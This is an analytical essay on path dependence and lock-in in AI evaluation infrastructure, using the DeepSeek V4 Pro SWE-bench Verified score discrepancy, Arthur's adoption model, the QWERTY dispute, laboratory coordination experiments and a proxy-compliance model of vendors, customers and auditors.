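# Path dependence in AI evaluation: early choices of tools, auditors and standards

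## What AI evaluation infrastructure is, and what locking it in would mean

AI evaluation is the practice of testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it could cause. Companies publish test scores when they release a model, buyers compare them, and governments have begun to rely on them. Every score depends on shared resources: sets of test questions, software that runs them, computers, access to the model, and the money and agreements that keep all this going. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls these resources evaluation infrastructure. Most of it is only a few years old. People chose many of its parts quickly, for a research paper or a product launch, and some of those parts now influence purchasing decisions and law. An early choice could therefore lock in a bad way of testing. It is not yet known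 whether that is likely, or whether opening the tools and decisions to outsiders from the start would prevent it.

### One score from start to finish

In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports a score of 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran the same model on the same test and got 74%. Both figures could be right, because each depends on many choices, and different people made those choices.

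SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Each task comes from a problem that the developers of an open-source Python project have already fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write the change. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. A group of researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023. OpenAI found many of its tasks unfair and worked with the researchers on a cleaner set. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each. A serious complaint from any one reviewer was enough to remove a task, and this removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and the researchers kept 500. The researchers still maintain the benchmark and can repair it. Anyone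 else may copy and edit the tasks, but scores on the edited version can't be compared with scores on the original.

The harness is the software that gives a benchmark's tasks to a model, collects the answers and computes the score. For programming tests, it works with a scaffold, the loop and tools that let a model open files, run commands and try again. DeepSeek used its own framework, with a command line and a file editor, and capped it at 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens (chunks of text, usually slightly shorter than a word). Only DeepSeek can change that framework. Such choices can change scores substantially. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 had scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The research group Epoch AI judges that the scaffold determines the result as much as the model's ability.

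DeepSeek then recorded the score in a table, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.2 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It chose the table's layout and which rivals to include. The SWE-bench researchers run every model in the same bare scaffold for one version of their official leaderboard, but they caution that results from the scaffold's first and second major releases may not be comparable. The number of tasks also varies. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch uses 484, which matters very little (about 0.1 points in the case it checked), whereas its overhaul of the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

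CAISI, the outside evaluator, used the standard agent from Inspect, an open-source harness, with a budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens, a different unit from the one DeepSeek used for its limit. To rule out a faulty installation, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a different benchmark. CAISI states that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than others', probably because of the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% in CAISI's test against 80.8% in DeepSeek's table, a drop of 1.8 points, while DeepSeek's model dropped 6.6 points, which turned a near tie into a gap of five points. On 500 tasks, a change of a point or two could be chance, but the larger drop is harder to explain that way. CAISI could change its set-up at any time, but it would have to run the older models again.

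Officials see the summary of an evaluation, and its conclusion can depend on which benchmarks were used. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 trails the best American models by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures suggest about two. Much of that difference comes from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including one that CAISI keeps private. After an earlier CAISI evaluation, in 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the statement and adds that CAISI had called its results preliminary. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports AI evaluation in federal purchasing. An agency can usually revise its own purchasing rules if they rely on a score, but only the legislature can remove a score from a statute.

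Nobody in this case was an auditor in the strict sense, since CAISI did not check DeepSeek against stated criteria. Auditors, written standards and laws are the upper layers of the system and are less developed than the lower ones.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed tasks with a scoring rule | Its maintainers, who lose comparability with old scores |
| Harness | Software that gives the tasks, collects answers and computes the score | Whoever runs the test, who must then re-run older models |
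| Result format | Agreed structure for recording a score and the settings behind it | The people who publish and read results, acting together |
| Leaderboard | Public ranking of scores | Its operator |
| Evaluator | Organisation that tests models, with or without a rule to check against | Whoever grants access to the model or funds the testing |
| Auditor | Outside party that checks claims or compliance against stated criteria and issues a conclusion | The client, unless a law sets conditions |
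| Documentary standard | Agreed written way of doing something, issued by a recognised body | The body's members, under its own procedure |
| Law | Binding duty to test, report or undergo an audit | A legislature, or a regulator with delegated powers |

In most industries the written standard comes first, and evaluations check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that in AI, evaluations came first and now stand in for standards that nobody has agreed on. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the EU AI Act already obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The material available for writing those protocols is whatever evaluators already use.

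### Path dependence, lock-in and plain popularity

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events, and not only on the merits of the options. For example, the first people to cross a lawn after rain leave a track, and others follow it. The path ends up where the first few happened to walk, though it may still be a good one. The economist W. Brian Arthur formally modeled the idea in the 1980s.

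Lock-in means that users keep a choice, even if a better option exists, because the switching cost is too high or many of them would have to move at once. Wall sockets are an example, since no household can adopt a better plug alone. The switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to move, such as the time it takes to redirect every standing payment after changing banks. A network effect makes a product more useful to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is of little use to someone whose friends don't have it.

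Converters and gatekeepers can loosen such a state. A converter is software or a rule that lets users of one system work with another, like a travel adapter for those wall sockets. A gatekeeper, such as a browser maker or a regulator, can exclude those who do not meet its conditions. For example, airlines that refuse oversized cabin bags have changed what luggage makers sell.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk, attributes lock-in more to coordination, sunk costs and organisational routines than to technical superiority. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, uses a stricter definition, in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. That definition is too strict for testing tools, because one can nearly always write another benchmark. Lock-in of these tools depends on how hard it is to get others to use the new benchmark.

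An old choice can also look inferior today even though nobody could have known better at the time. Lock-in is remediable if people could have avoided the inferior choice with what they knew then, and doing so would have been worthwhile. For example, a customer's lock-in is remediable if they sign a ten-year phone contract when they can see that a monthly one is available at nearly the same price.

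Popularity is a much weaker condition than lock-in, because a popular tool can quickly lose its users if it gets worse. SWE-bench Verified seems to be an example. It became a standard figure in the announcements of leading models, but in February 2026 OpenAI dropped it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The company withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. One of the most prominent users therefore moved away from two benchmarks in five months, and the only visible expense was its audits.

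*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which deals with dependence on AI suppliers, proposes measuring lock-in by portability, retraining costs and observed switching. By the last measure, OpenAI's move away from SWE-bench Verified suggests that the benchmark was popular rather than locked in. Other users were slower to switch. DeepSeek and CAISI both still reported SWE-bench Verified scores that spring, perhaps because older models already had scores on it.

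The method of building the benchmark did persist. Both benchmarks turn past changes to software projects into tasks and grade the answers with tests from those projects, and OpenAI found tests in both that reject correct answers. Switching benchmarks was easy, but the new one had the same defect. According to Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, people usually respond to a worn-out benchmark by building a better one and treating the failure as a local technical fault, when it may belong to the wider system. Anyone who looks for lock-in only in named products would miss the persistence of a shared method.

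### Four kinds of openness

People call a tool "open" in four senses, and a tool can be open in one sense but not in others. If its specification is open, anyone may read the rules. If its code is open, anyone may use the software. If its process is open, anyone may take part in changing the rules. If its results are open, anyone may inspect the outputs.

SWE-bench Verified had much of this from the start. Anyone could download the tasks, and OpenAI released the screeners' judgements and instructions. Process is harder to assess from outside, and a public code repository does not guarantee it. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audits the whole of the successor benchmark and judges 15 to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. The post's author raised the problem in the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

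Openness also did some damage. The software projects behind SWE-bench are public, including the fixes, so they end up in models' training data. When OpenAI checked for this contamination, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Opening a test fully makes it less useful because part of its value depends on keeping the answers secret. Harnesses and result formats lose far less when outsiders can read them. Anyone who claims that early openness protects against bad practice therefore has to specify which layer and which kind of openness they mean.

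### What counts as poor practice

"Poor practice" is too vague to be useful unless it is tied to faults that an outsider can observe. Three such faults are enough to define it for AI evaluation.

One is a score that does not measure what people think it measures. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a human or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. METR, which tests AI models, does not interpret this result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dated from 2025.

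The benchmark can also mark correct solutions as wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. Because OpenAI picked tasks that its model struggled with, the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but these 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the 500. Scores therefore give too much credit on some tasks and too little on others, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

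Published results also often omit the settings used in the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic item needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which governs how random a model's answers are. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same thing, the developers' records had none of these fields filled in, while the outsiders' had 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported any score. Where several organisations had, their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that never reached the shared records, so actual reporting could be a bit better than these figures suggest.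 Even so, the DeepSeek score, with two independent reporters and a paragraph of settings from each, is unusually well documented.

The remaining fault is that assessors depend on those they assess. Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure, and continue to run and repeat the tests over time. Much of the field falls short of this standard because the companies under test and institutions in a few rich countries control most of what an evaluation needs. In the twelve African projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, data, funding and model access achieved partial independence at most. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint international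 exercise in 2025 and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Money is a more familiar source of dependence, and Dave and colleagues note the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their evaluators or buy other services from them.

Dependence is a warning sign, but it does not prove that a given score is bad. OpenAI helped to build SWE-bench Verified, reported its own models' scores on it, and then published the audit that discredited it. However, by then the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and there was little left to gain.

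### Too soon or too late

Some fear that the field will settle on something bad too early. The UK AI Security Institute reports growing agreement among government institutes on core principles, but says that best practice for evaluating whole AI systems is not yet settled. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it came out against SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after that benchmark's launch. A law that named either benchmark would probably have stopped being useful before its first court case. Settling on a bad benchmark could also harm AI development itself. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that once a benchmark becomes a de facto standard, developers build the kind of system that does well on it.

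The opposite fear is that evaluation stays fragmented for too long. Abdu and Jacobs point out that voluntary standards may lose their force when too many compete, and that a loose supply of benchmarks lets people choose among them strategically. NIST (2026) lists testing and evaluation methods among the topics where others have called urgently for AI standards. Waiting can also close off options. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which concerns the neighbouring field that studies the inner workings of models, answers the objection that it is too early for standards by arguing that research may soon be too vast and varied to organise after the fact. It proposes open discussion and drafts that people keep revising, rather than a finished rulebook at the outset. UK AISI reports that the international network of government institutes has completed a first shared guidance document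 on best practice, which should make evaluations easier to compare.

Both sides have a point. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) describes widely adopted benchmarks as shared yardsticks that make comparison easier but also pull research towards whatever they measure. However, the two fears often concern different layers of the infrastructure. An agreed way to record the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget would make a discrepancy like DeepSeek's easier to trace without committing anyone to SWE-bench. A single approved benchmark, or a short list of approved auditors, is a much riskier commitment. But even a modest format has required fields, and people who have built software around those fields will be reluctant to change them.

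How large that risk is cannot be settled from AI evaluation alone, which is too young to show what lasts. Internet protocols, certificate authorities and financial reporting formats have longer histories. To compare them, one has to ask the same things of each:

1. What did people choose early, and who chose it?
2. Which kinds of openness did the choice have?
3. Which defect persisted, and for how long?
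4. Who removed it, and at what cost?

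## Economic models of lock-in and laboratory tests of them

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether a market can settle on a poor choice by accident and then fail to leave it. Their models set out the conditions this would require, and experiments with paid volunteers test whether people in that position get stuck. AI evaluation meets some of these conditions and clearly fails others.

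### Arthur's model with two harnesses

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two technologies competing for many adopters, who arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. Half lean towards one technology and half towards the other. Each permanently adopts whichever is worth more to it when it arrives. The key assumption is increasing returns, meaning that every adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter, because experience improves it or because there are more people to share work with. The paper was not published in a journal until 1989, after six years and 14 rewrites by the count of IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote it.

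Suppose that AI labs choose between two harnesses, A and B. In this example, which uses invented numbers, half of the labs value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 6. Each harness gains 1 in value for every lab that has already adopted it. Let a and b be the numbers of labs already using A and B.

1. A lab that leans towards A compares 10 + a with 6 + b. It gives up A only if b − a is more than 4, so B must lead by at least 5. At a lead of exactly 4 the two are worth the same, and the lab keeps its favourite.
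2. Labs that lean towards B reason in the same way, so they give up B once A leads by 5.
3. While the lead is 4 or less, every lab follows its own taste. The lead then moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails.
4. Once either harness leads by 5, labs of both kinds choose it. Its lead can only grow, and the other harness never gains another user.

Let T(d) be the expected number of further adoptions before the market locks in, when one harness leads by d. The next adoption is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), and T is zero at a lead of 5 on either side. The solution is T(d) = 25 − d², so a market that starts level takes 25 adoptions on average to lock in. By the same method, a harness that leads by d wins with probability (5 + d)/10. The first adoption therefore raises a harness's chance of winning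 from 50% to 60%, and a lead of three raises it to 80%.

This process does not favour the better technology, and small incentives stop working once the lead is large. If A leads by 30, A is worth 26 points more than B even to a lab that leans towards B. If someone then discovers a fault that lowers A's value to every user by 20 points, new labs still choose A, although all of them would be better off if everyone had chosen B. Without the fault, a grant worth 20 points to each lab that adopted B would also have failed to change their choice.

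Lock-in depends on the gains from adoption continuing to grow. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if those gains level off. In the example, if the fifth and later adopters added nothing, no gap in popularity could outweigh a lab's own preference. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread, and these tend to share the market. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites.

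Arthur also assumed that anyone may use either technology, and he explicitly excluded patented and secret methods. The markets in his model still lock in, so open code alone does not protect against this kind of lock-in.

### What a converter changes

A converter could give the users of each harness three quarters of the network benefit of the other, for instance by translating most tasks written for B so that they run on A. A lab that leans towards A would then compare 10 + a + ¾b with 6 + b + ¾a, which puts A ahead by 4 − ¼(b − a). The lab gives up A only when b − a is more than 16, so the lead needed rises from 5 to 17. By the same equation as before, the average wait is 17², or 289 adoptions. The first adoption raises a harness's chances only from 50% to about 53%.

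| Share of the other harness's network benefit that the converter passes on | Lead that locks the market | Average adoptions until then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 |
| Half | 9 | 81 |
| Three quarters | 17 | 289 |
| Nine tenths | 41 | 1,681 |
| All | No lead is enough | Never |

An imperfect converter only delays lock-in, but in a small field a delay may be enough. If only 40 labs ever choose a harness, the chance of lock-in is about 83% without the converter and about 1% with it.

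Arthur mentions the case where a technology's value also depends on its rival's adopters and says that similar barriers appear, but he does not work through it. The example's figure of three quarters is generous. Converters between AI result formats exist, but they cannot restore a setting that nobody recorded.

### When nobody moves first

Arthur's model assumes that adopters choose once and never reconsider. In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner gave the classic explanation of why real organisations, which can reconsider, might still keep a standard they all dislike. If every firm prefers the new standard and knows that the others do too, they all switch. The last firm would follow once all the others had switched, the firm before it can foresee this and so switches too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But if firms are unsure of each other's preferences,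 one that mildly prefers the new standard may wait for a more enthusiastic firm to switch first. If all of them have only a mild preference, none switches. Economists call this excess inertia.

Two labs might each earn 5 from an old result format and 8 from a new one, but a lab that switches alone earns 2. Switching gains a lab 3 if the other follows and loses it 3 otherwise, so a lab switches only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to follow. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, makes the same point with railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. The internet's slow move to IPv6, a newer address system, raises a similar problem on a far larger scale.

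Firms can overcome excess inertia by talking to each other if they agree about switching. This is a reason to value open process in particular. When users say in a public forum what they would switch to, they remove some of the doubt that keeps them in place, whereas they can't learn each other's plans from published code.

Agreement is harder to reach if somebody has to pay. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey put two players on platforms that might be incompatible and did not let them communicate. If the platforms were incompatible, exactly one player had to switch to make them match, and whoever switched paid for it. If both switched, both paid and the platforms still did not match. When each player switches with probability p, the chance that exactly one does is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half and is 32% when p is 0.2. When compatible platforms always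 succeeded, players became less willing to switch as the cost rose, much as the theory predicted. When compatible platforms could still fail by chance, a cost also made players more reluctant to switch at the start, but a large cost had no more effect than a small one.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a further difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do, but change has become slow and expensive by the time the harm is obvious. In the worked example, one early adoption shifts the odds by ten percentage points, whereas an improvement worth 20 points has no effect once A is far ahead.

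A converter lengthens the period in which a fault is easy to correct, even if nobody knows in advance what the fault will be, though it doesn't resolve the dilemma. This benefit is probably the best argument these models offer for early openness. The argument applies to an open specification, since outsiders need to read a format's rules before they can write a converter for it.

### Is a locked-in choice a mistake?

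Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of this literature. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early events often matter but deny that this usually means the market has failed. They also distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

| Degree | What happened | Example from AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists and does no harm | Everyone records a score as a percentage when a fraction would do equally well |
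| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | A benchmark loses its value because of a model ability that no one foresaw |
| Third | The choice is bad, and people could have known this and arranged something better at a cost worth paying | Labs leave the prompt out of published results although they know that it changes scores |

Only the third degree is remediable lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on the subject support claims of it with examples of the two weaker degrees. They also define "remediable" strictly. If arranging a switch would cost more than it gains, they count staying put as efficient, even if people are unhappy with it.

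Liebowitz and Margolis mainly criticize a numerical example from the 1989 version of Arthur's paper. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B's value grows faster as people join. In Arthur's account, the first adopter takes A and everyone else follows. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the outcome depends on what people know. If payoffs depend on the final number of users, B is better for everybody once there are more than thirty. Adopters who can see the table and expect a large market would all pick B from the start. If they can't see it but somebody else can, that person could profit by buying the rights to B, paying early adopters to join and recovering the money from later ones. With 100 expected adopters, the owner of B could spend up to 2,090 on attracting early adopters and the owner of A only 1,450, so B should win. Remediable lock-in therefore requires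 someone who knows enough to choose correctly but can't profit from that knowledge.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with home video recorders. They say that Sony's Betamax and VHS were nearly the same technically, except that VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer. Many people believe instead that Betamax was the better format and lost by bad luck, and IIASA's account of Arthur's work repeats the claim. Sony had the American market almost to itself for close to two years. RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's head start did not last, because buyers could see a difference they cared about.

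However, both video formats had wealthy owners. The escape from lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe depends on an owner who can pay early users to switch and recover the money from later ones. Nobody can charge the later users of a free harness or a public result format, so a foundation or a government would have to pay for the move instead. Anyone may also copy an open tool and repair it, but the repaired copy starts with no users.

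### The QWERTY dispute

Both sides of the debate over lock-in have used the QWERTY keyboard as a test case. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, tells how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals had found ways to avoid the jamming, and some sold an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that suffice for over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

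David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which people learned on Remington's layout from the beginning. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. He identifies three conditions: the parts of the system had to match, each layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and the investment in training was nearly irreversible. In his view, competition had driven the industry too early into "the wrong system".

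Whether QWERTY was the "wrong" choice depends on how it compares with the rival layout that August Dvorak patented with a colleague in 1932. David cites wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard repaid its cost within ten days. If that is right, QWERTY is a clear case of remediable lock-in, and a puzzling one, because any large employer could have made money by retraining its staff.

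The Navy evidence was weak. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account sympathetic to the newer layout, says the 1944 study had fourteen typists. Engineerguy identifies the report's author as Lieutenant August Dvorak himself. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for the US government, did its own test and found QWERTY at least as efficient. Later research up to the 1970s found little or no advantage for Dvorak, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) used these problems to rebut David in *The Fable of the Keys*, but the story kept spreading. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) cites a Harvard Law Review article that used the keyboard to argue that luck alone picks winners. Galbraith and Kay (2025) go further than the earlier critics and argue that QWERTY was deliberately designed and efficient.

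The history of touch typing is still good evidence that one keyboard layout persisted because typists and machines had to match. But there is only weak evidence that a much better layout was available and worth the trouble of switching. In an awkward parallel with AI evaluation, an inventor tested his own product on a small sample, and a leading economist was still relying on the result forty years later.

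### Laboratory experiments

In an experiment, the researchers decide which option is inferior and how long its head start lasts. With keyboards, nobody can say for certain which is best, and historians can't repeat the events of the 1880s.

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had groups of four choose between two platforms. Each group had two players of one type and two of another, comparable to buyers and sellers, and a player earned more when more of the opposite type were on the same platform. A market lasted fifteen rounds. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was available for the first five rounds, and then the other opened. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, reports that 80 people took part. Where the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it took four rounds to reach a 90% share. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009)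 quotes the overall result that no group got stuck on the inferior platform in any of the sixty markets. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the triumph of an inferior platform is mainly a theoretical concern and seldom a problem in real markets.

The payoffs, printed in full in Heggedal and Helland's *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), suggest why escape was easy. In one version, each player earned 9 points after the fee if all four were on the better platform, and 7 if all four were on the worse one. A player who left the worse platform alone dropped to 1 point. But a player needed only one partner to leave without loss, because if one buyer and one seller left together, each still earned 7, while the two who stayed fell to 5. Switching was also free, everyone knew the payoffs, and players could choose again every round.

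Heggedal and Helland then showed that the result was fragile. They recruited 108 business students in Norway and first repeated the original experiment. The better platform's share stayed above 80% after the eighth round whenever players had a choice. Other groups got the same payoffs with one number changed. A player who was the only one of their type on the worse platform, with both players of the opposite type there, now received 24 points before the fee instead of 13. Such a position can't last, because the other player of the same type would want to join or the players of the opposite type would leave. Standard theory implies that the change should make no difference, but the better platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten rounds. Heggedal and Helland attribute this to simple learning, in which people repeat whatever has recently paid well.

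These groups did not lock in to the worse platform either. In the final set of rounds, players changed platform 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. That resembles a field that cannot agree on a standard more than one stuck with a bad standard. But when the inferior platform had come first, players were about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the changed payoffs, and about 9 points less likely under the original payoffs, though the second estimate is less certain.

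In other experiments, groups did get stuck. In a game that the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil made famous in 1990, each member of a group chooses how much effort to make. Each person's pay rises with the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses and falls with their own effort. Everyone knows that the group does best if all its members choose the highest level. Large groups still fell to the lowest level within a few rounds and stayed there, while most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest level.

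Arithmetic explains much of the effect of group size. Suppose that each person is 90% likely to choose high effort. The chance that all the other players choose high effort is then 90% with one other player, 73% with three and only 21% with fifteen. A cautious player in a large group therefore lowers their effort, which confirms the others' fears in the next round.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let such groups fall into low effort and then raised the reward for coordinating, and many groups recovered. A large increase worked no better than a small one, and groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there after the reward came down again. This is more hopeful than Arthur's model, in which a modest subsidy after lock-in has no effect. The results differ because Arthur's newcomers face many past adopters who will never switch, while Brandts and Cooper's players were all still deciding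 and could see each other respond.

The experiments disagree mainly because they require different amounts of cooperation. Hossain and Morgan's players needed only one partner to start safely, while in the effort game a single player who made little effort could ruin the outcome for everyone, and larger groups made this worse. Choosing a harness is more like Hossain and Morgan's game, since two labs already gain something by sharing a better one. Adopting a result format is more like the effort game if the format is useful only when every publisher fills it in.

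None of these experiments tests the worst case for AI evaluation, where users can't tell which option is inferior, because the players saw a table of payoffs. Users of SWE-bench Verified saw a score, and it took a detailed audit to reveal how many of the hard tasks had faulty tests. If no one can see a fault, neither buyers nor the clever investor whom Liebowitz and Margolis imagine has a reason to act. Open results help because they let outsiders look for the fault.

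### When customers cannot leave

Lock-in can also do harm by weakening supervision, even if the product is the best available. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* models this with an AI vendor, a customer and a regulator. The vendor decides how easy its system is to check and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys only if the vendor's documentation meets a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. The regulator can punish the vendor for harm only if evidence emerges.

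In the model, a customer monitors its vendor because evidence of a fault lets it demand compensation or threaten to leave. Lock-in makes the threat to leave less credible because switching is costly. The model divides the value of evidence to the customer by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost, so the value falls to a half when s is 1 and to a tenth when s is 9. The customer then monitors less, less evidence reaches the regulator, and the vendor expects smaller penalties and spends less on safety. The vendor's documentation stays exactly at the required minimum, because making its system easier to check would cost money and expose it to more penalties. The paper uses the term "proxy compliance" for cases like this, where a vendor satisfies the visible requirement but falls short on the real safety work.

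A worked example in the paper starts from a 60% risk of harm if the vendor does nothing.

| Setting | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's reduction of the risk | Remaining risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost (s = 9), no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Low switching cost (s = 1), no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Low switching cost, strong independent audits | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

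Making it easier to leave cuts the remaining risk by about 27%, which is useful but far from enough. Audits can do the rest. With these numbers the vendor reduces the risk by exactly as much as its exposure to enforcement, so the exposure must reach 0.6 to eliminate the harm. The required documentation provides 0.181 of that without any monitoring by the customer, and audits have to supply the other 0.419. (These are points on an index and do not translate into a number of inspections.)

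The vendor removes all the risk if audit strength is at least 0.419, whether the switching cost is high or low. Customers then have nothing left to monitor, so their ability to leave no longer matters. The bottom row of the table assumes an audit strength of 1, which is more than twice what is needed even when customers are firmly locked in. Easier switching still helps when audit strength is below 0.419.

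This result depends on whether the audits are real. The paper warns that companies may adopt audits for appearances, and that a captured auditor adds almost nothing to the vendor's exposure. Its model takes the strength of independent audits as given. In practice, the vendor often chooses the auditor, pays it and controls its access, which could make the 0.419 much smaller. The model also covers only one vendor at one moment and uses illustrative numbers, so it offers a plausible mechanism but provides little evidence about the size of the effect in a real market.

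In the model, a duty to report incidents and liability for harm both increase the vendor's spending on safety, and neither depends on the customer. The reporting duty gives the regulator evidence directly, provided the reports are complete and somebody follows them up. Liability works even if nobody inspected the system beforehand. Audits are therefore not the only substitute for customers who can leave.

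### Which layers meet the assumptions

No single model fits all of AI evaluation. The table gives a rough match for each layer, based on judgements about structure because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

| Layer | Does use by others make it more valuable? | What leaving requires | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes, because scores become comparable | New scores for older models | Arthur's, weakened because a lab can report several benchmarks |
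| Harness | Yes, but the gain probably levels off | Re-running tests and rewriting add-ons | Arthur's, with room for several survivors |
| Result format | Yes, strongly | A joint move by those who publish and those who read | Excess inertia, eased by converters |
| Leaderboard | Yes, because readers go where the models are | A joint move by developers and readers | Hossain and Morgan's platforms |
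| Evaluator | Somewhat, through reputation and comparable results | New access agreements | Proxy compliance, if the vendor controls access |
| Auditor | Little, apart from reputation | A new contract and time to learn the client's systems | Proxy compliance |
| Documentary standard | Yes, strongly | Agreement among the members of the body | Excess inertia |
| Law | Users have no choice | A new decision by the legislature or regulator | The Collingridge dilemma |

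Harnesses look less vulnerable to lock-in than Arthur's model first suggests. His adopters choose one technology permanently, while an AI lab can keep two harnesses on the same computer. The benefit of extra users is also limited, because early users find bugs and contribute tasks, but the five-hundredth probably adds much less than the fifth. DeepSeek and CAISI were each able to use their own harness on the same benchmark, although this made their scores hard to compare.

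Result formats meet the conditions much better. A format has little value to a lab that uses it alone, and changing it requires many parties to move together. Converters are also easiest to build at this layer. However, the most important fault may be the habit of omitting the prompt and the token limit, which has little to do with any one format. Labs that omit these settings now will omit them in a new format too, unless a gatekeeper refuses incomplete records. Labs have known for years that these settings change scores, so the omission is one of the better candidates for remediable lock-in.

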